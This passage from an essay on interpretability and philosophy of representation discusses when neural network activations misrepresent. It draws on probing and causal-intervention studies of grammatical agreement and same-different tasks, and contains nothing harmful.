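Researchers could turn this into an experiment by showing a dark field to a network that predicts the next frame of a video, and comparing its prediction with the frame in which a light comes on. They could then repeat the run with the horse feature held at zero. If the network predicted a horse in the first run and a cow in the second, the activation caused the error. If it gave a horse and a cow equal probability in the first run, the commenter's test would give no reason to call the activation a mistake.

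But a good prediction can turn out false. With natural logarithms, a prediction that gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 if the animal is a horse and 3.00 if it is a cow. A prediction that gives each animal 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way. If 95% of such shapes are horses, the confident prediction has an average loss of only 0.20, so it is a much better policy even though it was wrong about this cow. A "bad prediction" can mean one that turned out false or one that the evidence didn't support, and the confident prediction is bad only in the first sense.

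Other parts of the network also affect the prediction. If a second feature cancels the first one's effect, for example, the test will find no mistake even if the first does represent horses. Other parts may also cause errors themselves. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods of correcting language models' errors in a safety-critical task, and reports that the methods could not correct them despite near-perfect internal representations. So a wrong output doesn't show that a particular activation was mistaken.

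Some networks also make few predictions that this test can use. A classifier predicts only a label, and a language model predicts words, so for a language model the test again depends on whether it predicted the text well.

### Errors that a system can correct

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) also relies on failed predictions, but it defines content by how a system learns from them. A representation's content is the property that the representation is likely to indicate better, in a given environment, if the system revises it by correcting its own errors. For example, an animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack as well as float. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal can give quacking more weight in future. It can detect its mistake without a teacher by comparing what it expected with what it then perceived.

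Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell tigers from cats, so her past abilities can't explain why this was a mistake. But she would almost certainly learn to tell them apart, so Buckner concludes that her representation already meant "cat". In the same way, the horse activation is a mistake if the system would learn from the cow's horns and mooing to respond less to similar shapes in the dark. If it kept responding to them however often its predictions failed, the feature would not represent "horse".

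An experiment with ravens shows what evidence for such a content might look like. Ravens hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven can see them, but they could be responding to the other bird's gaze rather than to the fact that it sees them. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole while recorded raven sounds played on the other side, they behaved as if a competitor were watching. The ravens had no gaze to respond to, so Buckner takes the result as evidence that they represent "seeing" rather than "line of gaze". In a comparable test of the horse feature, researchers would train the network to recognize a new sign of horses, such as hoofprints, and check whether the feature came to respond to it and to improve predictions in new situations.

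Most networks in use can't learn in this way, because engineers usually stop changing the weights when training ends. We could ask how the feature would change if training resumed, but the answer depends on the training data. On a farm with both animals, the feature would probably come to respond more selectively to horses. On a farm with only cows, it might come to track cows, and its activation for the cow at night would then have been correct. Buckner accepts that content depends on the environment. But when the weights are fixed, someone has to choose the environment for this imagined training, so the standard for what counts as a mistake no longer comes only from the network.

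A language model can adjust to new information without changing its weights. If the animal moos in the next sentence, the horse activation may fall. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning from examples within a prompt may give even an untuned model a standard beyond next-word prediction. For Buckner, the system must not only correct one error but also tend to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely in future. A language model with fixed weights loses such adjustments when it starts on a new text.

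The theory applies even less well to classifiers. Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, because the person who provides the labels does what a theory of content should explain. He also assigns contents to representations that whole animals have, and a single feature may not play a comparable role in a network.

If a network continues to learn, researchers can test the label "horse" by repeatedly showing it cows at night, along with what happens next. A harder case for the theory would be a network whose camera is too poor for it ever to learn to tell the two animals apart in the dark. If the feature still helped the network find horses because it tracked them fairly well, many people would want to say that the feature represents horses and is sometimes mistaken. Buckner, however, explicitly refuses to assign contents that go beyond what a system could ever learn to discriminate.

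### The task that explains success

Nicholas Shea's theory allows the network with the poor camera to be mistaken. As Williams explains it, the theory starts with the whole system's behaviour. A system's task is to produce the kinds of outcome that led it to keep behaving as it does, whether through natural selection, its own survival or learning from feedback. An internal state represents something if its correspondence to that thing explains the system's success at the task.

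The task of a classifier trained on accurate labels is to label horses as horses. If the feature contributes to this task because its activation correlates with horses, it represents horses, and its activation for the cow is a mistake even if the network could never learn to avoid it. This also partly answers the objection that training selects whole networks and not their parts. The feature gets its content from its contribution to the network's task, so it need not have been selected separately for detecting horses.

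Williams discusses two conditions for such a contribution: downstream processing must be sensitive to the internal state, and success must depend on how closely that state corresponds to the property. To test the label "horse", researchers could adjust the feature to match horses more closely, separately adjust it to match horse-like outlines more closely, and compare how much each change improves the classifier's answers. If downstream parts combine an outline signal with other clues, such as colour, the closer match with outlines may help more. "Horse" would then be the wrong content, and the activation for the cow might be correct.

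Williams proposes a similar comparison for language models, between facts and the statistics of text. We can separate the two in cases where they differ. Australia may be one such case, because writers may mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Success must mean producing probable continuations for a model trained only on text, and giving true answers for one that engineers have tuned to be truthful.

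*More than Correlation* (2023), which Williams discusses, came close to such a test. The experimenters used a probe to find directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and changed the models' activations along them. Moving a city's activation away from its correct position made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little. This is evidence that the models used the directions. But the experimenters scored the answers for truth, although both models had only learned to predict text. They also didn't compare the effect of matching geography with the effect of matching patterns of words.

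### When the interpreter sets the standard

Williams wants a model's training to determine its task, whereas Harding's tests let researchers stipulate the task. Some philosophers go further and hold that content depends on interpretation. According to Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if others can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Frances Egan regards contents as theoretical posits. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, summarises her view as the claim that interpreters project content onto physical states, which have no content independently of a theorist.

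On a view like Egan's, whether the network was mistaken about the cow depends partly on why someone is describing it, so two people can give different answers without either being wrong. A farmer who uses the network to count horses has reason to say that the feature represents horses and activates by mistake in the dark. An engineer who uses the same network to stop a vehicle for large animals may say that the feature represents large animals and activated correctly.

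This doesn't make every label equally good, because labels lead to different predictions. We would expect the denoising network to give the cow a horse's mane if the feature represents horses, but not if it represents "horse or cow at night". The network's errors are therefore useful evidence about which label is better. Researchers often judge an account of a network's circuits by how closely it preserves the full network's behaviour, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separately tests whether it also reproduces the network's errors. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, similarly treat belief in language models as a matter of degree, so that the better a state meets their criteria for belief, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

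Wu uses a stricter notion of misrepresentation, on which the system's own organisation must register the failure and an observer's judgement that the state doesn't match the world isn't enough. By this standard, a classifier that outputs "horse" and receives no further signal hasn't misrepresented the cow, while a network that detects a failed prediction and adjusts might have. Wu also argues that interpretive views don't explain what makes some physical systems suitable for this kind of interpretation.

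No single experiment could refute the interpretive view, but a pattern of results could count against it. If training records, failed predictions and further learning all supported "horse", whatever anyone wanted to use the network for, the interpreter would have little left to decide. But these kinds of evidence may conflict. Training without any night cows may leave open whether the feature represents "horse" or "horse-like outline", even though a confident prediction of a horse proves wrong when better light shows a cow. Someone relying on that prediction then has a reason to call the activation a mistake, but someone studying how the feature arose may not.

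## A grammatical error traced to a wrong internal reading

Grammar is a good place to test claims about misrepresentation because the correct answers are rarely in dispute. For example, "keys" is plural and takes "are", so a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" has made a grammatical error. But we can't tell from the output whether the model represented "keys" as singular, or represented it as plural and went wrong later.

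Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a way to find out. In her hypothetical example, engineers have tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding asks what would have to be true inside BERT for that explanation to be correct.

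### Three criteria and their tests

Harding suggests that a layer's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept criteria like these. Harding's own contribution is a test for each, built from probes.

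The activations pass the test for Information if researchers can train a successful probe, meaning one with a low average loss on inputs from outside its training set. This works because the loss sets a lower limit on the information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

As in the earlier measure of sensitivity, I stands for information and H for uncertainty. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about the property Z that remains once the activation h is known. Suppose Z is whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two are equally common. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, and if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

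To test for Use, researchers remove some of this information and see whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers extract a word's part of speech from the activation. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She counts only plausible ones, so if the later part of a network can compute only linear functions, its stand-ins must be linear too. An intervention a, which turns the activation h into a(h), ablates the property if every successful and plausible probe g becomes less certain:

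H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The term g(h) stands for the probabilities that the probe gives to "noun", "verb" and so on. A probe that gives "verb" 0.9 and "noun" 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, which rises to 1 bit if the intervention makes the two equally likely. The intervention must also leave other properties alone. For every probe k that reads some other property, such as tense, Harding requires that

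D(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

The test for a particular misrepresentation uses a correction instead of an ablation. If p is the true answer, which gives "noun" a probability of 1 for "waltzes", an intervention corrects the activation if it moves every plausible probe closer to p, again without disturbing other properties:

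D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

By Harding's definition, the activation misrepresents the property if and only if such a correction improves the system's output. So the researcher's explanation of BERT's error is correct only if BERT gives "grammatical" a higher probability after the correction.

Harding applies her definition of Use to one input at a time, and by that definition BERT would not be using the information that caused this error. A probe's uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the probe is right, so a confident reading of "waltzes" as a verb counts as carrying a lot of information. Ablating that information would make the reading uncertain instead of confidently wrong, which might improve the output. It makes more sense to establish Use on sentences that the network reads correctly, and then test the correction on the one it got wrong.

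### Three possible results of a correction

Suppose a network gives "are" a probability of only 0.30 after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" the remaining 0.70. A probe on the activation at "keys" gives "plural" a probability of 0.20. Researchers change the activation until the probe gives "plural" 0.90. The true answer is "plural", so the divergence from it falls from −ln 0.20 = 1.61 to −ln 0.90 = 0.11. A second probe, for whether "keys" is the subject of the sentence, gives "yes" 0.95 before the change and 0.94 after it, a divergence of about 0.001. As far as these two probes can show, this is a proper correction. The network then processes the rest of the phrase, with one of three results:

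| Result | Probability of "are" | Loss | Harding's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction helps | 0.30 → 0.80 | 1.20 → 0.22 | number misrepresented |
| It changes nothing | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.20 → 1.20 | not misrepresented |
| It hurts | 0.30 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 2.30 | not misrepresented |

The first result is good evidence that the network misread "keys" and that the misreading contributed to the error. The other two are harder to interpret than the definition suggests. If the prediction doesn't change, the later layers may not use this activation, but the network may also have stored the same wrong reading in a second place. Harding warns that backup mechanisms can cancel the effect of an intervention. If the correction makes the prediction worse, the later layers may respond to this direction in the opposite way to the probe, or the intervention may have pushed the activation outside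 the range they normally receive. Harding suggests looking at how an intervention changes the prediction at each later layer, not only at the end, which could show whether the correction had an effect that was later cancelled.

### Correcting a language model in mid-sentence

Harding had already worked on an experiment of this form. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries its activations forward, partly in a "memory cell". Gulordava and colleagues had trained this LSTM, which had two layers of 650 units, to predict the next word of English text.

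The test checked whether the model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect form. At least three words separated each verb from its subject, and nouns of the opposite grammatical number, called attractors, could come between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the attractor is "cabinet". The test set contained 41 original sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. The model chose the correct form in 78.1% of the originals and 70.7% of the variants.

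The team trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the model's activations at each word. Probes on the second layer's memory cell were correct 91% of the time on average in sentences where the model went on to choose the right verb, and 65% in sentences where it chose the wrong one. The team then trained a separate probe for each position in sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In the sentences that the model got wrong, these probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after it.

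A probe that chooses between two answers and is wrong more than half the time has found a signal that points to the wrong answer. If the effect is real, the activations after the attractor carried the attractor's number, or something close to it. This looks more like misrepresentation than forgetting, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe those activations as no longer containing any information about number.

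The team then corrected the model as it read. They paused it just after the subject, applied their probes to the hidden activations and memory cells, and compared the probes' predictions with the subject's true number. They calculated which small change to each activation would most reduce the probes' error, made that change and let the model continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense variants. The correction also persisted, as the probes remained more accurate at later words.

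This is the first of the three results in the invented example, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to a rise from 32 to 35 correct originals out of 41, and from 261 to 279 correct variants out of 369. Counting any new errors, the total fell by about a third on the originals and a sixth on the variants. A misreading at the subject is a good explanation for the sentences that changed from wrong to right. Most of the model's errors remained, either because the correction was too small or because the problem was elsewhere.

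The experiment also only partly met Harding's later conditions. The team checked that the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but did not use probes to check that other specific properties had stayed the same. They also trained their probes on the verb's number, which in these sentences always matches the subject's. Because they made the change at the subject, several words before the verb, they more plausibly corrected a record of the subject than directly pushed the model towards a verb.

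### Correct information and a wrong answer

A network can also give a wrong answer while the right information is still readable inside it. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, found signs of this in Basque, where a noun's ending shows both its number and its grammatical role. For example, the ending "-ek" on the word for "cashier" shows that several cashiers are acting on someone or something. The researchers removed such endings from sentences and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them.

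When the network restored a word's ending correctly, probes could read the word's grammatical number from the activations with 95.0% accuracy and its grammatical role with 93.5%. When the network got the ending wrong, accuracy was still 74.7% for number and 69.7% for role. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the activations largely contain the information needed for the right ending even when the network chooses the wrong one. Baker and colleagues would classify this kind of error as misuse rather than misrepresentation.

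The evidence for misuse is weaker than it looks. The team did not report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common number for the failed words. For the words that the network got right, this would have been correct 67.3% of the time, so the probes' 74.7% accuracy on the failed words may not be much better. The team also seems to have trained the probes for the failed words on failed words only. If the network had represented every singular noun among them as plural and every plural noun as singular, a probe trained only on these words could still learn to reverse the reading and recover the right number every time.

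In sentences containing the verb "da" ("is"), another linear probe predicted whether a word belonged to the verb closest to it. The probe was right 70.2% of the time where the network had restored the ending correctly, but only 56.2% where it had not, which is worse than always giving the more common answer (62.4%). So the network may often have represented a noun's number correctly but connected the noun to the wrong verb. Researchers could test this with Harding's method by correcting the number in one run and the connection in another, and seeing which correction restored the right ending.

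### Grammatical number in larger models

Newer models make few mistakes of this kind on simple sentences. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B almost always chooses the correct verb in examples such as "The parents near the cars were" and "The parent near the cars was". Researchers therefore often study grammatical number by causing errors instead of repairing them.

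Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied subject-verb agreement in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. In each, he looked for directions at the last word of a prompt that both varied a lot and strongly affected the choice between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were". He scored agreement by the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When he kept only a single direction in a late layer, the score was at least 0.91 in every model, and when he reversed that direction, the score was at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

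These results are strong evidence of Use. But when Schiffman removed the direction, the score fell to 0.25 or less, well below chance. An ablation in Harding's sense should leave a model uncertain about number, but these models tended to choose the wrong verb. The rest of the activation may have contained an opposing signal, perhaps from nouns like "cabinets".

What the direction represents is also unclear. Schiffman takes it to be a general variable for grammatical number, because changing it during longer texts also disrupted verbs that he had not used to find it. But he found it through the choice of verb, at the word just before the verb, so it may represent that a plural verb should come next rather than that the subject is plural. Usually both are true or both are false, so sentences in which only one is true are a better test.

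Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study how Pythia-70M, a small model, processes sentences like "The boys that the mother sees are tall". The verb right after "mother" should be singular, because "mother" is its subject. But the model copies the plural number of "boys" to later words, and a latent that promotes plural verbs becomes active on "mother". When the team removed this latent, the model's preference for a singular verb grew.

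If the latent represents that "boys" is plural, it was correct, and removing it improved the output by deleting accurate information, but if it represents that a plural verb comes next, it was wrong. The plural noun caused the activation, while the later layers' response is right only if a plural verb follows. Neander and Millikan disagree about the frog's prey detector for a similar reason. A researcher can't use Harding's test to choose between these labels, because the test requires naming the property before correcting anything.

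Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that a successful intervention can be misleading. When they manually activated one latent at the end of phrases like "The boys that the mother sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal runs, though, its activation there did not depend on whether the main subject was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the later verb agree with "boys". The intervention showed how the later layers would respond to such a signal, but not that they normally receive it. Researchers therefore need to establish both Information and Use for the same construction.

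Their results also suggest that a feature can misrepresent something by staying inactive. Nearly all the number latents they found in the first layer of Pythia and two larger models were active for plural nouns rather than singular ones. The models seem to treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. If so, an inactive plural latent on "keys" would lead the later layers to treat the word as singular.

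### Doubts about probes and interventions

A probe with enough capacity can learn to work out a property even if the network never does. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which researchers assign the labels at random, for example by tossing a coin once for each noun to decide whether to call it "singular" or "plural". A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If it learns them well, its success at reading the real property shows little about the network. Harding sees control tasks as a way of narrowing down which probes are plausible stand-ins for the network's later layers, on the assumption that those layers don't work by memorisation.

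*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar control to interventions. The sentences stay the same, but arbitrary words replace the verb forms that the intervention is supposed to promote. If the intervention works through grammatical number, it should not work for these words. If it does, it may simply be powerful enough to make the model produce any word the researchers choose.

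An ablation also has to remove the right amount. Ravfogel, Elazar and others developed a technique in which researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used this technique to remove the directions for a property from BERT's activations, then measured how its predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

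Harding argues that this technique may remove too little, because a non-linear probe can sometimes still read the property afterwards, so later layers might be able to as well. It can also remove too much, because different properties may share directions. Suppose an activation consists of two values, 2 and 1. A probe for grammatical number uses only the first value, while a probe for whether the word is the subject adds 0.8 times the first to 0.6 times the second, which gives 2.2. Removing grammatical number sets the first value to zero, and the second probe's reading drops to 0.6. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the cause may be the weakened information about whether the word is the subject, rather than the loss of grammatical number.

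Researchers could avoid some of these side effects by replacing an activation with one from a nearly identical sentence, such as one with "key" in place of "keys". But this assumes that the network represented the second sentence correctly, which may be just what they want to find out. Harding instead suggests adding a penalty to the kind of correction that Giulianelli and colleagues used:

quantity to minimise = error about number + λ₁ × change in property 1 + λ₂ × change in property 2 + …

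Each λ sets how much weight a change in that property gets. Researchers still have to decide which properties to include, and nobody can train a probe for every property. Comparing the correction with random changes of the same size would give some idea of how much disturbance to expect. Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

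### The choice of task

Harding's definition of misrepresentation depends on whether the output gets better, and the researcher decides what "better" means. An example from Giulianelli and colleagues shows how much this matters. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model gave "suggest" a score of −5.70 and the correct "suggests" −5.75. The paper calls these scores perplexities, but they appear to be logarithms of probabilities, so higher is better. After the correction, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, and the model passed the agreement test. If the logarithms are natural, the correct verb had become about twice as probable as the incorrect one.

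The model was trained by a different standard, which scores only the words that occur in a text. By that standard, the score for "suggests" improved by only 0.06, while the scores for "in" and "2003" each got worse by about 0.02. The correction barely changed how well the model predicted the sentence, because it mainly made the wrong verb less likely. Both standards show a change in the same direction in this case, but the misrepresentation looks trivial by the training standard, despite looking serious by the other.

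Suppose the task is to predict essays by learners of English who often write "The keys to the cabinet is". Moving the activation at "keys" towards "plural" might then make the predictions worse. If it did, the activation would not have misrepresented the number of "keys" by Harding's definition, even if every probe classified it as singular. It seems better to say that the model misrepresented the number and that the error happened to help with this task.

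Harding deliberately leaves the choice of task open so that researchers can study tasks the model wasn't trained for. To know whether the network was wrong by its own standard, they need an independent justification for the task, such as what training rewarded. The probes can't provide this standard either, because researchers also supply the true labels that define a correction.

### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

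In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that the third criterion is unnecessary. Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, without claiming that all are necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about the thing, that the system can exploit that information, that exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the thing, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

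None of these conditions refers to error or success. Harding, following Shea, wants representation to help explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to help explain why it fails. Yetman replies that neither is enough to explain the outcome, because it also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is accurate only for the highways will do fine as long as they stay on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can never misrepresent, since nobody can know something false.

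The examples do count against Harding's test. For the driver on the highways, correcting the side streets on the map would change nothing, so by her definition the map would not misrepresent them. For the traveller with the reversed compass, correcting an error in the map might make things worse. The map could be plainly wrong in both cases, which match the second and third results in the example of the keys.

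But the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, and Harding presents it as one of several "building blocks" for a theory, not as a necessary condition. The examples don't count against it in this form. A map with the wrong side streets is a clear case of misrepresentation. Knowledge can't be false, just as an accurate map can't be inaccurate, but only because we wouldn't call it knowledge if it were. The map itself could have been wrong, and so could the belief of someone who knows something.

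Harding's third criterion is also worth keeping because it excludes labels that fit every activation. Suppose an activation makes a model choose a plural verb whenever the subject is plural, and also whenever a plural attractor follows a singular subject. The activation carries complete information about the property "plural subject, or singular subject with a plural attractor". The model robustly uses this information to produce plural verbs, and the activation plays a causal role. On a natural reading of Yetman's conditions, the activation therefore represents this combined property, and the model's grammatical errors never involve a misrepresentation, which is the disjunction problem again. Harding's criterion excludes the combined label, but it doesn't settle which narrower label is right.

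Yetman could reply that producing plural verbs in both situations doesn't count as behaviour related to the combined property, but would then need to say what does count without relying on a distinction between correct and mistaken responses. Yetman's other complaint, that Harding ties representation too closely to a single task, is easier to accept. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and a representation of grammatical number should likewise help a model with pronouns as well as verbs. Researchers who think a model misread "keys" as singular could therefore check whether it also writes "it" instead of "they", and whether the same correction fixes both the verb and the pronoun.

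## A network that judges same and different

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a guess about what an activation represents. An account of the whole computation is a better source of such guesses, because it gives every internal state a role. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this idea using a task from psychologists' long-running study of abstract thought. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Two diamonds are like two smiling faces, and a diamond with a square is like a smiling face with a frowning one, but two diamonds are not like a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

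The obvious method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Written as a simple causal model, which we can call M, it has three steps:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Each A stands for one of the four objects and is either 0 or 1. C = 1 means that the pairs are alike. Engineers would build M from three identical logic gates.

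### Swapping one comparison

A network could give all the right answers without working like M. Researchers test whether it works like M using interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with the values the same units had on another input, the source. They then make the matching replacement in M and check whether the network and M give the same output.

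For example, the base could be (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0). On the base, M has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the pairs are not alike. On the source, B₁ = 0. Copying this value into the base makes both comparisons 0, and M's output changes to "alike". If a group of units in the network has the same role as B₁, copying their activations from the source should change the network's answer in the same way.

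M is a causal abstraction of the network if some translation between the two makes all such changes match:

τ(network after change i) = M after change ω(i)

Here τ turns the network's activations into values of M's variables, and ω turns a change to the network into a change to M. Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and M give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input. Interchange accuracy is more demanding because it also tests combinations of internal states that may not arise from any single input.

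### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network that M fits. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The units h₁ and h₂ are equal only when both are zero, which happens when x₁ = x₂. The translation therefore sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄. If we write p for the size of the difference within the first pair and q for the second, the remaining layers compute

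y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

and the network answers "alike" when y is 0. The two weights of 0.99 must be negative. With plus signs, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) would give y = 1.98 and the answer "not alike", although both pairs contain different numbers. The formula in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version of the network also has minus signs.

| Input | p | q | y | Network's answer | Correct answer |
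|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike | alike |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | alike | alike |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike | not alike |
| (200, 0, 1, 0) | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike | alike |

The result of the swap described above matches M's prediction in this network. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the run on (0, 1, 0, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 0, 1) makes p and q both 1, so y drops to 0 and the answer becomes "alike". M's predictions are also correct for every other choice of base and source among the 16 possible inputs of zeros and ones. M therefore fits the network perfectly on these inputs, the only ones for which Geiger, Harding and Icard claim a fit.

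The network makes a mistake on the last row of the table, which lies outside that range. Both comparisons are right, since h₁ is 200 and h₂ is 0, while h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. By the translation, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the answer should be "alike".

Copying activations from one run into another helps locate the fault. If we copy the first pair's activations into a run on (0, 0, 0, 0), y is 2 and the network correctly answers "not alike". If we copy the second pair's instead, y is 0.01 and the answer is again correct. Each pair's activations act as "different" when the other pair matches, and the error appears only when the last layers combine them. Baker and colleagues would call this misuse. If the network had misread the second pair as matching, that pair's copied activations would act as "same" in the new run too.

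### Finding the comparisons in a trained network

Nobody designed the internal states of a trained network to match M. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the same task. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and this network also made no mistakes on pairs of objects it had never seen. They then searched for two groups of units that did the jobs of B₁ and B₂. The best groups in the first layer reached an interchange accuracy of only 0.60, where guessing would give about 0.5.

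The search failed because the network spread each comparison over many units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs like a rotation by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For (1, 1) the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is "yes", and for (0, 1) it is −0.34 + 0.94 = 0.60, so the answer is "no". Copying the first input's value from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should produce a "yes". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "no". But if we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "yes". This works because the network keeps the two inputs separate, in directions that don't line up with its units.

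The team's method, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation to make swaps have the effects that M predicts. In the first layer of the same-different network, it reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 with eight of the 16 rotated dimensions assigned to each comparison. The closest match using whole units reached 0.73. No rotation worked well in the later layers, where the best accuracy was 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third.

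High interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee that M's labels are right, so the team also looked inside the states it had found. A direction that seems to represent whether two objects match might instead store both objects, leaving the network to compare them later. In the same-different network, the team could not find the first object's identity within the state for the first comparison, which suggests that the state represents the relation itself. The team got the opposite result with BERT, which it had tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "taxi" implies "car". Swaps gave an accuracy of 1.00 for a variable that recorded whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split the state for this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the state stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

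### A model under which the network never errs

M fits the trained network perfectly only because the network makes no mistakes. Suppose M nearly fits another network, but whenever the second pair is a square and a diamond, that network enters the state it normally enters for matching objects and then gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard would describe this kind of near fit as misrepresentation.

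But we could also change one line of M to get a new model, M*:

B₂* = 1 if A₃ = A₄ or if the second pair is a square and a diamond, otherwise 0

M* fits the network exactly. Under M*, the state means "the same, or a square and a diamond", which was true. On this reading, the last step compared two correct results, so nothing inside the network went wrong. If we also use M* to define the task, even the output is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and causal tests can't solve it, since M* passes every test that M passes and the ones M fails. Anyone who says the network made a mistake needs a reason to prefer M, the less accurate model.

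A poor fit with M doesn't by itself show a mistake. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tuned the language model GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They then tested whether its layers held the sum of the first two numbers as a separate quantity. In the middle layers this was only partly true. The failed swaps suggest that the model handles different inputs in different ways. They can't reflect mistakes about the sum, since every answer was right.

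Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several simple models, each of which covers some of the inputs. On a second task, in true-or-false logic, no single model fitted perfectly on more than half of the inputs, but one combination did so on 75% and another on 88%. An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), had searched for the largest set of inputs on which one simple model fits exactly.

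A combined model looks a little like M*, because it improves the fit by treating some inputs as special cases. But as Pîslar and colleagues point out, a model with no internal steps, which just maps inputs to outputs, always fits perfectly and explains nothing. We need some way to tell special cases that reveal how the network works from those that only hide its errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard briefly suggest three reasons for preferring M: it may be simpler, it may predict better, and the system may tend to correct its departures from M.

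### The cost of listing exceptions

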